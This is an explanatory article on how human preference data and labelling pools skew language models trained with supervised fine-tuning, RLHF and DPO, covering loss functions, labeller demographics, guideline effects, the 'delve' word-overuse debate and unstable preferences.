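# How biased human feedback shapes language models: RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

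## What are supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and where do human judgements enter them?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are the two main ways developers train a language model on human judgements. In SFT, the model learns to imitate example answers. In RLHF, people compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred.

Both methods follow pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. A pretrained model can reproduce many facts but does not reliably answer a prompt. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B. It completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continued with text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the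 calendar. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built with SFT, RLHF and related methods, gave the name and the dates of office and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF both rely on people to decide what a good answer looks like, but those decisions enter at different points. For example, suppose the prompt "Is it better to rent or to buy a home?" has two reasonable answers. Answer X leans towards buying, and answer Y leans towards renting.

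### The prompt in supervised fine-tuning

A labeller (a person who writes example answers or compares model answers) reads the prompt and writes a reply, say X. The developers put the pair into a dataset with thousands of others and train the model to make each reply more probable, word by word. Write x for the prompt, y for the reply, w₁, w₂ and so on for its words, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to the reply. Training then drives down a number known as the cross-entropy loss:

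loss = −log π(y | x) = −log π(w₁ | x) − log π(w₂ | x, w₁) − …

The loss is summed over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the largest corrections come where the labeller wrote something to which the model gave a low probability. The loss doesn't measure whether the reply is good. If the labeller wrote that house prices never fall, training raises the probability of that sentence just as it would for a true one.

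The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who wrote the example answers, and an SFT dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Tülu 3 later used around a million examples, most of them written by other models such as GPT-4o, and Lambert judges that model-written answers have largely displaced human ones in SFT. Human judgement still enters, because people choose the prompts and set the filters, and the model that writes the answers reflects what it learned from its own developers' labellers.

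### The same prompt in RLHF

RLHF starts with a model already trained with SFT. The model writes several answers to the rent-or-buy question, and a labeller says which is better. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues gathered such rankings for about 33,000 prompts. These records, called preference data, contain only relative judgements, so the chosen answer may be wrong as long as the other was worse. Some developers let labellers mark how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-point scale, but commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

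The developers next fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score r(x, y). It is usually a copy of the language model with the last layer swapped for one that outputs a number. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how preferences arise. Write y⁺ for the answer the labeller chose and y⁻ for the one the labeller rejected:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

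loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scored answer is preferred 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

In the last stage the language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No labeller reads these answers. OpenAI's 31,000 prompts for this stage carried no human labels at all. The aim is to maximise

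average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over prompts and over answers the model itself produces. Here π₀ is the reference model, normally the SFT model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model has moved from it. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). An answer that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference model therefore costs 0.69β. The KL coefficient β sets the price of straying, and a small β lets the reward model's scores dominate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

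### DPO and best-of-N selection

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that, because the best possible model for the penalised objective follows directly from the scores and the reference model, one can run the relation backwards and read a score off the language model itself: β times the log of how much more likely an answer has become since the reference model. Putting that score into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

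loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest changes where the model's implied scores rank the two in the wrong order. In the DPO paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF on summarisation, dialogue and control of sentiment. Lambert reports that methods with a full reinforcement learning loop have still come out ahead in practice, though they require much more engineering work. The term "preference optimisation" covers both DPO and RLHF, along with any other training on comparisons.

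Best-of-N selection does not change the language model. The model writes N answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top one. The selected answers still have a different distribution from the reference model's, and researchers have long given the KL distance between the two as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.8 for N = 16. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), this formula is only an upper bound. In one of its examples, the model has just two equally likely answers, so selection can at most double the probability of the better one, and the distance approaches log 2, about 0.69, as N grows. A developer can also fine-tune the model on the winning answers, a technique known as rejection sampling, in which case the labellers' preferences influence the model through the ordinary SFT loss.

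### Structural differences between the methods

| Method | What people supply | Rejected answers in the data? | Answers that training or selection works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example answers | No | A fixed set |
| RLHF | Comparisons | Yes | The model's own new answers |
| DPO | Comparisons | Yes | A fixed set of pairs |
| Best-of-N | Comparisons, through a reward model | Yes | The model's own new answers, with no change to the model |

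An SFT dataset contains examples of what to write but none of what to avoid. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites SFT as a form of reinforcement learning. The implied reward is zero for every answer except the labeller's own, which gets a reward of 1/π(y | x), so the reward grows as that answer becomes less likely under the model. Even an equally good paraphrase gets zero reward. In RLHF, the reward model scores whatever the language model writes, including answers unlike any that labellers saw. This lets RLHF give feedback beyond the labelled examples, but the reward model can also mis-score text that no person has checked.

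The two methods also overlap. In OpenAI's pipeline, the final model and the reward model both started from the SFT model, which was also the reference for the KL penalty and the source of most of the answers that labellers compared. The influence ran the other way too, since Ouyang and colleagues picked their final SFT model by its reward-model score. If an SFT model almost always recommends buying, labellers will seldom see a good case for renting, and the penalty will discourage the model from moving towards one later. RLHF therefore inherits the skew of its SFT stage before labellers compare any answers. Experiments that compare "SFT" with "RLHF" are therefore usually comparing SFT alone with SFT followed by RLHF.

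### What counts as feedback in 2025 and 2026

Hired labellers remain the standard source of comparisons, but they are expensive. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and describes a contract of about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks as small. Ordinary users also supply feedback when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or when an application shows them two answers and asks which they like. Lambert notes in the chapter *Preference Data* that companies differ in whether they train on these clicks or only use them to evaluate their models. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it can't be used directly in the Bradley–Terry loss, which requires a comparison between two answers, though some newer algorithms can train on single ratings.

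The third source is another language model. An AI judge compares two answers for less than a cent, often using a written set of principles or a checklist made for each prompt, and such judges have biases of their own. Human judgement enters through the wording of the principles and through whatever was used to train the judge. For some prompts, a program can check the answer instead, such as whether a mathematical result is correct or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g as the user asked. Reinforcement learning on such checks has taken a growing share of training since late 2024. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, went through a large round of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then SFT on about 800,000 selected examples, then a final round that mixed automatic checks with reward models fitted to preferences. Questions that no program can check, such as whether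 to rent or buy, still depend on human or AI preferences. The leading laboratories have not made public how they divide this work between humans and AI.

### Systematic bias, label noise and disagreement

People use "bias" for at least three different things that can happen to these labels. One is systematic bias, a skew in one direction. Suppose the population a model will serve favours answer X in 45% of comparisons, while the labelling pool favours it in 60%. More data from the same pool will not remove this 15-point gap. With 100 comparisons, the measured share would typically fall within about 5 points of 60%, and with 10,000, within about half a point, so a bigger dataset only estimates the pool's preference more precisely.

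Label noise, by contrast, pulls a preference towards an even split. If the pool of labellers matches the population and one click in ten lands on the wrong answer, whichever answer the labeller meant to choose, the share for X moves from 45% to 46%. Errors of this sort cannot turn a minority view into a majority one as long as they make up less than half of all clicks.

The 45 to 55 split itself is not an error. People differ in their savings, plans and taste for risk, and they answer accordingly. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses the word "noise" only for variation that hides a true label, such as lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and treats disagreement that comes from labellers' beliefs and experience as signal. Disagreement of this second kind seems to be more common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis by Zhang and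 colleagues of two public preference datasets, in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement and pure labelling error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. A case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separated the variation in a set of labels into parts due to hard items, stable differences between labellers, and particular pairs of labellers who regularly agreed or clashed, and found a pattern too regular to be random error. Most preference datasets discard this information because they keep only one labeller's choice or a single consensus label for each comparison.

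Agreement between labellers, the usual quality statistic, cannot distinguish the three. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure would arise if labellers split 84% to 16% on every comparison, or if they were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest. Agreement also doesn't measure systematic bias, since a pool in which everyone recommends buying would score 100%. Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference data are high in noise and low in bias, while AI preference data are the reverse, needs similar caution. It is a practitioner's comparison between two sources, and a human pool can be "low-bias" relative to AI data and still be 15 points away from the population.

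### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each answer. It is well calibrated if 80 of the answers are right and overconfident if only 60 are.

The definition needs a standard for what counts as correct, and a reward model can be judged against more than one. In the example, a reward model that gives X a 60% chance of beating Y matches the labelling pool's preferences exactly but is off by 15 percentage points for the population. For a language model that answers factual questions, the standard is the truth, and a labeller who prefers a confident tone may reward an inaccurate answer.

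## Who labels the data, and how does the make-up of the pool skew the labels?

Most public knowledge about labelling pools comes from papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022. Both companies' pools were small or dominated by a small core, and neither resembled the people who now use chatbots.

### Known labelling pools

OpenAI hired its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey by Ouyang and colleagues. Among those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other countries, including Albania, India and Zimbabwe, had one respondent each. About three-quarters were under 35 and none was over 64. Seventeen of the 19 had a university degree. These figures are rough because each respondent accounts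 for about five percentage points and about half the team did not reply.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected its "helpful and harmless" comparison data, which many researchers still use. Anthropic recruited US workers from Upwork and from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It also tried international workers but judged their work worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. About 20 workers produced some 80% of the data.

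For the "harmless" part, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful answers, a practice called red teaming. A related Anthropic paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), counts 324 such workers, 115 of whom filled in a demographic survey. Of those 115, 94 described themselves as white and one as Hispanic. Nobody was under 25, and 66% had at least a college degree, twice the US figure of 33%.

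The workforce has since grown. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers. According to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the people Cox interviewed for that article worked for Mercor, which recruits such workers and calls them experts.

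Some of these contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, which the rules forbid. Another person, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Interviews with a handful of people can't show how common either habit is. Random choices only add label noise, but a labeller who copies a chatbot's verdict adds that chatbot's preferences, and if many labellers consult the same one, the labels become systematically biased.

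Nobody outside the companies knows much about the nationality, age or education of the labelers in these newer pools. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model's developers have released both their full human preference data and an account of how they collected it.

### How differently do people label the same answers?

A skewed pool matters only if people outside it would have chosen differently. The largest test of this is a survey reported in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a project led by researchers at Meta. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each national sample to the population on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had picked three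 of the answers by hand, two from opposite ends of a known divide in values and one that was balanced. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3.

Most of the prompts concerned two divides that political scientists use to compare societies: traditional against secular-rational values, and survival (economic and physical security) against self-expression. For example, if someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, one answer might offer the comfort of faith and another might say that healing takes time. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores for each person. In all five countries the averages clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The 21 language models that the researchers tested in English fell almost entirely into the secular and self-expressive combination.

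This is good evidence that people in the same country want different answers. It probably overstates how often they would disagree over ordinary pairs of answers, because the researchers chose answers that differed widely. Each score also averages only a handful of choices, so some of the spread is due to chance.

Judgements of harm also vary, even in a narrow pool. In the red-teaming project, three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated on a five-point scale whether the attacker had got the model to say something bad. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

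Two public datasets record who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Kirk and colleagues, has 1,500 participants, including samples from the US and UK balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues released alongside their survey, has 3,603 labellers in the same five countries.

| Dataset | Labellers | Comparisons | Not in English | Labellers per prompt |
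|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Under 4% | Mostly one |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | About 20 made 80% of it | 169,352 | 0% | One |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | One |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | At least ten for 2,582 prompts |

There is no settled figure for how much of this variation is demographic and how much is individual. The survey shows that country alone leaves a great deal unexplained, since each country contains all four combinations of values. But some of the variation within a country may follow age, religion or education rather than personal taste. Separating demographic from individual variation requires several people's verdicts on the same prompt and many verdicts from each person. PRISM has only one labeller per prompt, which mixes differences between people with differences between prompts.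 Community Alignment has shared prompts and a median of 67 comparisons per labeller, so it allows a much cleaner calculation.

Balancing a pool of labelers by age, gender and country reduces skew only to the extent that those traits correlate with preferences. Two pools with identical demographics can still label differently, especially if they are small.

### How a pool becomes skewed

Recruitment narrows the pool of labellers before labelling begins. InstructGPT's data was over 96% English, so its labellers needed good English wherever they lived. OpenAI's researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech, which is a weak substitute for hiring members of those groups. Most of the prompts also came from a narrow group, OpenAI's customers. The company had admitted them from a waiting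 list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the employees' networks.

Screening can narrow the pool further. OpenAI tested how often applicants agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. For comparison, researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The test was meant to find careful labellers, but it can't distinguish carelessness from a different opinion. Suppose half the applicants share the researchers' outlook and agree with them 80% of the time, while the other half are just as careful but agree 70% of the time. On a 40-question test with a pass mark of 75%, about 84% of the first group and 31% of the second would pass, so about 73% of the resulting pool would share the researchers' outlook.

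Some evidence suggests that the effect was mild. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened labellers did. They also split the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers whose data they had seen, so they had not just memorised individual quirks. Neither check compares the pool with the public, because all the labellers came through the same vendors. A general preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 is also weak evidence about labellers' views on contested questions.

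Anthropic chose its regular workers by the sophistication and variety of the conversations they wrote, without screening for agreement with its researchers. It later found that the workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be noise, and some may reflect real differences in judgement. Selecting for sophisticated writing probably still skews the pool towards educated and fluent people.

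Even when recruitment is fair, having a few people do most of the labelling adds skew. If 20 people contribute 80% of the comparisons in equal shares, each accounts for 4% of the dataset. For a question on which every labeller has a fixed opinion, such a dataset is about as informative as one vote each from 31 people. If those 31 people were drawn at random from the public, the measured share would typically miss the true one by about 9 percentage points, however many comparisons they made. The Anthropic team checked whether its most prolific red-teamers had distorted its main results and found no significant influence, but those results concerned how easily people could attack different models, not which opinions the labels favoured. A small team does make it easier for researchers to talk closely with labellers, which is why OpenAI kept its own small.

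At a later step, majority voting reduces the share of minority preferences in the dataset. Suppose 30% of a pool prefers answer Y. If one randomly chosen labeller judges each comparison, Y wins 30% of the time and the dataset reflects the split. If three labellers vote, Y wins 22% of the time, with five it wins 16%, and with nine about 10%. A pool that favours an answer 60% of the time, as in the rent-or-buy example, would record it as the winner 65% of the time under three votes. Voting also corrects mistakes when there is a correct label. If each person gets it wrong one time in ten, three votes cut the error rate from 10% to under 3%.

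OpenAI paid for only one label for most comparisons, so it rarely had votes to count. This keeps minority choices in the data but makes them indistinguishable from errors. A model trained on all the labels together may still learn the average preference. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that this can be the wrong target, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group and that group's judgements might deserve extra weight.

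A well-balanced pool of labellers can still produce skewed labels if the answers on offer are too similar, because labellers cannot record a preference for an answer they aren't shown. Developers usually draw several answers independently from one model or from a few. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of such sets of four contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

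To test the effect on training, the researchers then took PRISM's prompts and replaced the original labellers with an AI judge that consistently chose the answer closer to a given set of values. With PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 models, neither SFT on the chosen answers nor DPO on the pairs moved a model much towards those values. With the deliberately varied answers, the fine-tuned models beat the original models in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons on the target values. The judge was the same throughout, so the difference came from the answers available, which limited both SFT and DPO.

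### Did labellers' own English make chatbots "delve"?

One popular claim is that ChatGPT uses words like "delve" so often because of who labelled its training data. The journalist Alex Hern suggested in 2024 that the cause was companies outsourcing labelling to African countries, since such words are more common in varieties of English such as Nigerian English. Some of these words also became more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, analysed 26.7 million abstracts from the biomedical database PubMed and found that "delves" rose from 0.2 to 14 uses per million words between 2020 and 2024. In about 10,000 abstracts that they had ChatGPT-3.5 write, the word appeared 183 times per million.

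The variety of English that labellers speak can explain why a model uses certain words so often only if training on human feedback made those words more frequent, labellers favoured texts that contain them, and they did so because of the English they speak.

There is fairly good evidence that the words come from a late stage of training. "Delves" appears between 0.3 and about 3 times per million words in PubMed, Wikipedia, a news collection and physics and mathematics preprints, so ordinary text is an unlikely source. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one with pretraining only and one with further training that included SFT, safety training and preference training with DPO. The further-trained version used "underscore" as a verb 29 times as often, and "nuanced" 84 times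 as often. Of 32 words that researchers had already linked to AI writing, 28 became more frequent. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most likely cause because nobody has shown that the other steps have this effect, but their comparison doesn't separate the steps.

It is less certain whether labellers like these words. In the 2024 paper, 201 participants in India compared abstracts with and without them and showed no significant preference. They disliked abstracts that opened with "delve", perhaps because they already associated it with AI. For the 2025 paper, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and the Philippines, 90% of them in Africa. They built 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words that the further-trained Llama overused. After Juzek and Ward excluded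 187 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the remaining participants picked that abstract in 52.4% of 4,039 choices.

The 52.4% preference for the word-rich abstracts is weaker evidence than it looks. The main test puts the probability of so large a preference arising by chance below 1%, but it treats every choice as independent, although each participant made up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between texts, but its very high significance comes from comparing the preference with zero, when an even split would be 0.5. From the published figures, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors above an even split. The experiment also did not directly test "delve", because the authors had removed all texts with the best-known AI words. When the word-rich abstract contained "nuanced", participants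 chose it only 46.6% of the time.

The claim about dialect has the least support. Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, which collects samples of English from different countries, and found no variety in which the overused words were especially common. This is weak evidence against Hern's explanation, because most of the samples contain only about a million words. A word as rare as "delve" would appear only a few times in each, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT labellers doesn't support the hypothesis either. It lists one Zimbabwean and no Nigerians, but 19 people in 2022 cannot represent every later pool.

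Other explanations fit the same facts. Labellers tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have learned younger people's word preferences. Labellers in a hurry may also treat formal vocabulary as a sign of quality, wherever they come from. The overused words also change between models, which a stable dialect among labellers would not by itself explain. In Juzek and Ward's tests, "delves" fell from 183 uses per million in ChatGPT-3.5 to 23 in the later GPT-4o-mini, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049.

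Neither experiment had a comparison group. All the participants lived in countries where the authors thought companies recruit labellers, so the results can't show whether American or British readers would have chosen differently. Human feedback is a plausible cause of the overused words, but the idea that they come from the labellers' dialect remains a guess until someone gives the same pairs of abstracts to both groups.

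## How do instructions and working conditions skew the labels?

Even a pool of labellers that matches the population can produce skewed labels, because their choices depend on the developer's instructions and their working conditions. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a user asked for an essay defending a false claim, the same labeller could prefer a fluent essay under the training instructions but rank it below another response under the evaluation instructions.

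### What guidelines ask for and what they leave open

Some guidelines decide matters of taste for the labellers. For the open dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA asked labellers to mark down answers in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments. If a model trained on these labels comments its code heavily, the reason may be the guidelines rather than programmers' preferences.

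Other guidelines leave the hard choices to the labeller. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 people compare long research reports on four criteria without weights, so that the labels would show how people trade one criterion off against another. Anthropic gave even less direction in 2022, letting its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

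Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied how labellers fill such gaps, using the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and a similar dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They had GPT-4o judge each pair of answers separately against each of 21 principles. In 15–20% of pairs, some principles favoured one answer and some favoured the other. In those cases, Anthropic's labellers most often sided with the principles that reject conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and gave low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. This ordering fits a dataset meant to reduce harm, but no principle always took priority.

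Even when the principles did not conflict, labellers chose against them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The labellers did not have these 21 principles, which came from a separate project on rules for chatbots, and some of the mismatches may be GPT-4o's mistakes. Buyl and colleagues therefore put it too strongly when they call these choices arbitrary, as does *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) when it describes them as misreading or ignoring the text.

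PKU-SafeRLHF gives clearer evidence that the question annotators are asked matters, because its labels compare the same answers on overall quality, helpfulness and safety. Buyl and colleagues inferred a ranking of the principles from each set of labels. The helpfulness ranking reversed the order of about 26% of pairs of principles relative to the overall ranking, and the safety ranking reversed about 32%.

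### Example answers that labellers copy

Instructions for people who write text often include a few examples, and writers tend to copy them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets that crowdworkers wrote to test language understanding. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one simple word pattern, and about 61% of the items that workers wrote contained it. In the QUOREF dataset, about 36% of the examples asked for someone's name in much the same words, and about 59% of the workers' questions did too.

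The pattern might simply suit the task, so the researchers also had ten graduate students write questions from instructions with and without examples. Of the questions about how long events last, 68% used "how long" when the instructions included examples and 38% when they didn't. For the QUOREF task, the name pattern appeared in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without. This small experiment suggests that the examples caused much, but not all, of the repetition. Adding more examples may not help. In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' text than in the instructions, and those five had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each writer a different random selection of examples.

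These workers mostly wrote test questions, but writing chatbot answers for SFT is similar work. If labellers copy the structure or opening of a sample answer, SFT directly makes the model more likely to produce it. When labellers compare answers for RLHF, they write nothing, so a sample answer can only influence which of the model's phrasings they favour.

### Changing only the question

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied what people were told before they compared pairs of options, though the options were short routes that a vehicle took across a grid, not chatbot answers. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. One route could earn more points while the other showed better decisions, so people could reasonably prefer either.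 Showing people the numbers relevant to one standard, or training them to judge by it, brought their choices close to that standard. Changing only the wording of the question also moved choices towards the intended standard, but the effect was statistically significant only for some standards and settings. The training no longer worked when people had to apply it in a new environment, possibly because they were tired.

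This is only indirect evidence about chatbot answers, because most language-model training compares single answers, where there is little difference between a good result and a good sequence of decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their choices when they believed they were training an AI, sometimes going against their own judgement to teach it a norm.

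The feedback format also affects the labels. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected ratings of single answers and, separately, rankings of pairs. The two disagreed in 58% of comparisons. The format used for evaluation changed which system looked better. When people ranked answers, best-of-N selection improved on the base model by 11.2 percentage points with a reward model trained on rankings and by 5.3 with one trained on ratings. When people rated answers, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

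A disagreement rate of 58% is probably not typical. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Coarse rating scales may explain part of the conflict between formats. When two answers had the same score out of five, labellers still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

Lambert notes that researchers have hardly studied how small changes to an interface affect preference data. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested six interfaces with 360 people. They recommend having people rank several options at once and mark how far apart the options are. Pairwise choices can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no set of Bradley–Terry scores can produce a ranking that fits all three choices.

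### Whose judgement should a labeller give?

Labellers may understand the guidelines fully and still not know whose standard to apply. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for them. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can supply evidence about facts or public opinion. Or they can exercise authority by deciding how the system should behave, as representatives of the people it affects. Each role calls for different questions and a different pool of labellers.

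| Role | A question that suggests it | Who should label | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | People who judge as the designers do | Mostly error |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this true? | People with relevant knowledge | Mostly error |
| Evidence about opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | A real division of opinion |
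| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | A random or representative sample | Something to settle by a fair procedure |

If the instructions do not specify the labellers' role, nobody can tell what a percentage in the data measures. Suppose the pool answering the rent-or-buy question matches the population perfectly. Half the labellers give their own view, and 45% of them choose X. The other half guess what the company wants, and 75% of them choose X. The dataset records 60% for X, as it would if the developers had recruited too many people who like buying. More representative recruitment would not close the 15-point gap between the dataset and the population's 45%, and nothing in the labels shows which explanation is right.

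Coyne finds this kind of ambiguity in real projects. Ouyang and colleagues stated that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, which is extension. But they told labellers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whether to apply company policy, community standards or the labellers' own sense of those words. Anthropic's approach looked more like gathering evidence, but its researchers discussed hard cases with workers in a chat channel, which mixed in the researchers' own views. Coyne treats this as a minor inconsistency, and it may have been necessary in practice.

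The roles of evidence and authority can coexist. A jury's verdict, for example, can carry weight both because jurors are likely to get the facts right and because a fair process selected them. Extension and evidence fit together when the designers want labellers to track the facts or public opinion. Extension and authority conflict, because picking labellers who agree with the designers removes the independence that would give their votes authority. A company that did this and presented the results as the public's choice would be misattributing its own decisions. Coyne proposes splitting the labelling into separate questions and choosing a role for each.

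The argument is conceptual. Coyne did not test whether labellers switch roles when the wording changes, and the suggestion that vague roles partly explain low agreement between labellers is also untested.

### Labels without opinions behind them

Sometimes the labeller has no view to report. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Social scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data also contain non-attitudes, along with opinions that people make up on the spot from whatever they happen to notice.

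Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave an identical answer to an identical prompt two scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers attribute this to an opinion formed on the spot, since neutrality can seem either balanced or evasive. The 44 cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. PRISM participants also scored several answers side by side, so a greeting may have scored lower when the other answers were better.

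The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. People's two ratings were within 15 points in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person rated one request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls at 100 and another at 0. These percentages are rough because there were only three pairs and one researcher decided that they were equivalent.

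*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a smaller test that used ordinary comparisons. Ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and slight preferences were the least stable. The 68% figure is uncertain by about 11 points either way, but it is close to the 73% agreement between different labellers at OpenAI. Some apparent disagreement between people may therefore arise because each person's own choices vary over a few days.

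Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable answers lean in one direction, unlike ordinary label noise, which would do little lasting damage. For each PluriHarms labeller, they measured how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. The half of labellers who were less consistent by this measure rated harm 13.19 points lower on average than the other half. They report that filtering out inconsistent labellers flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

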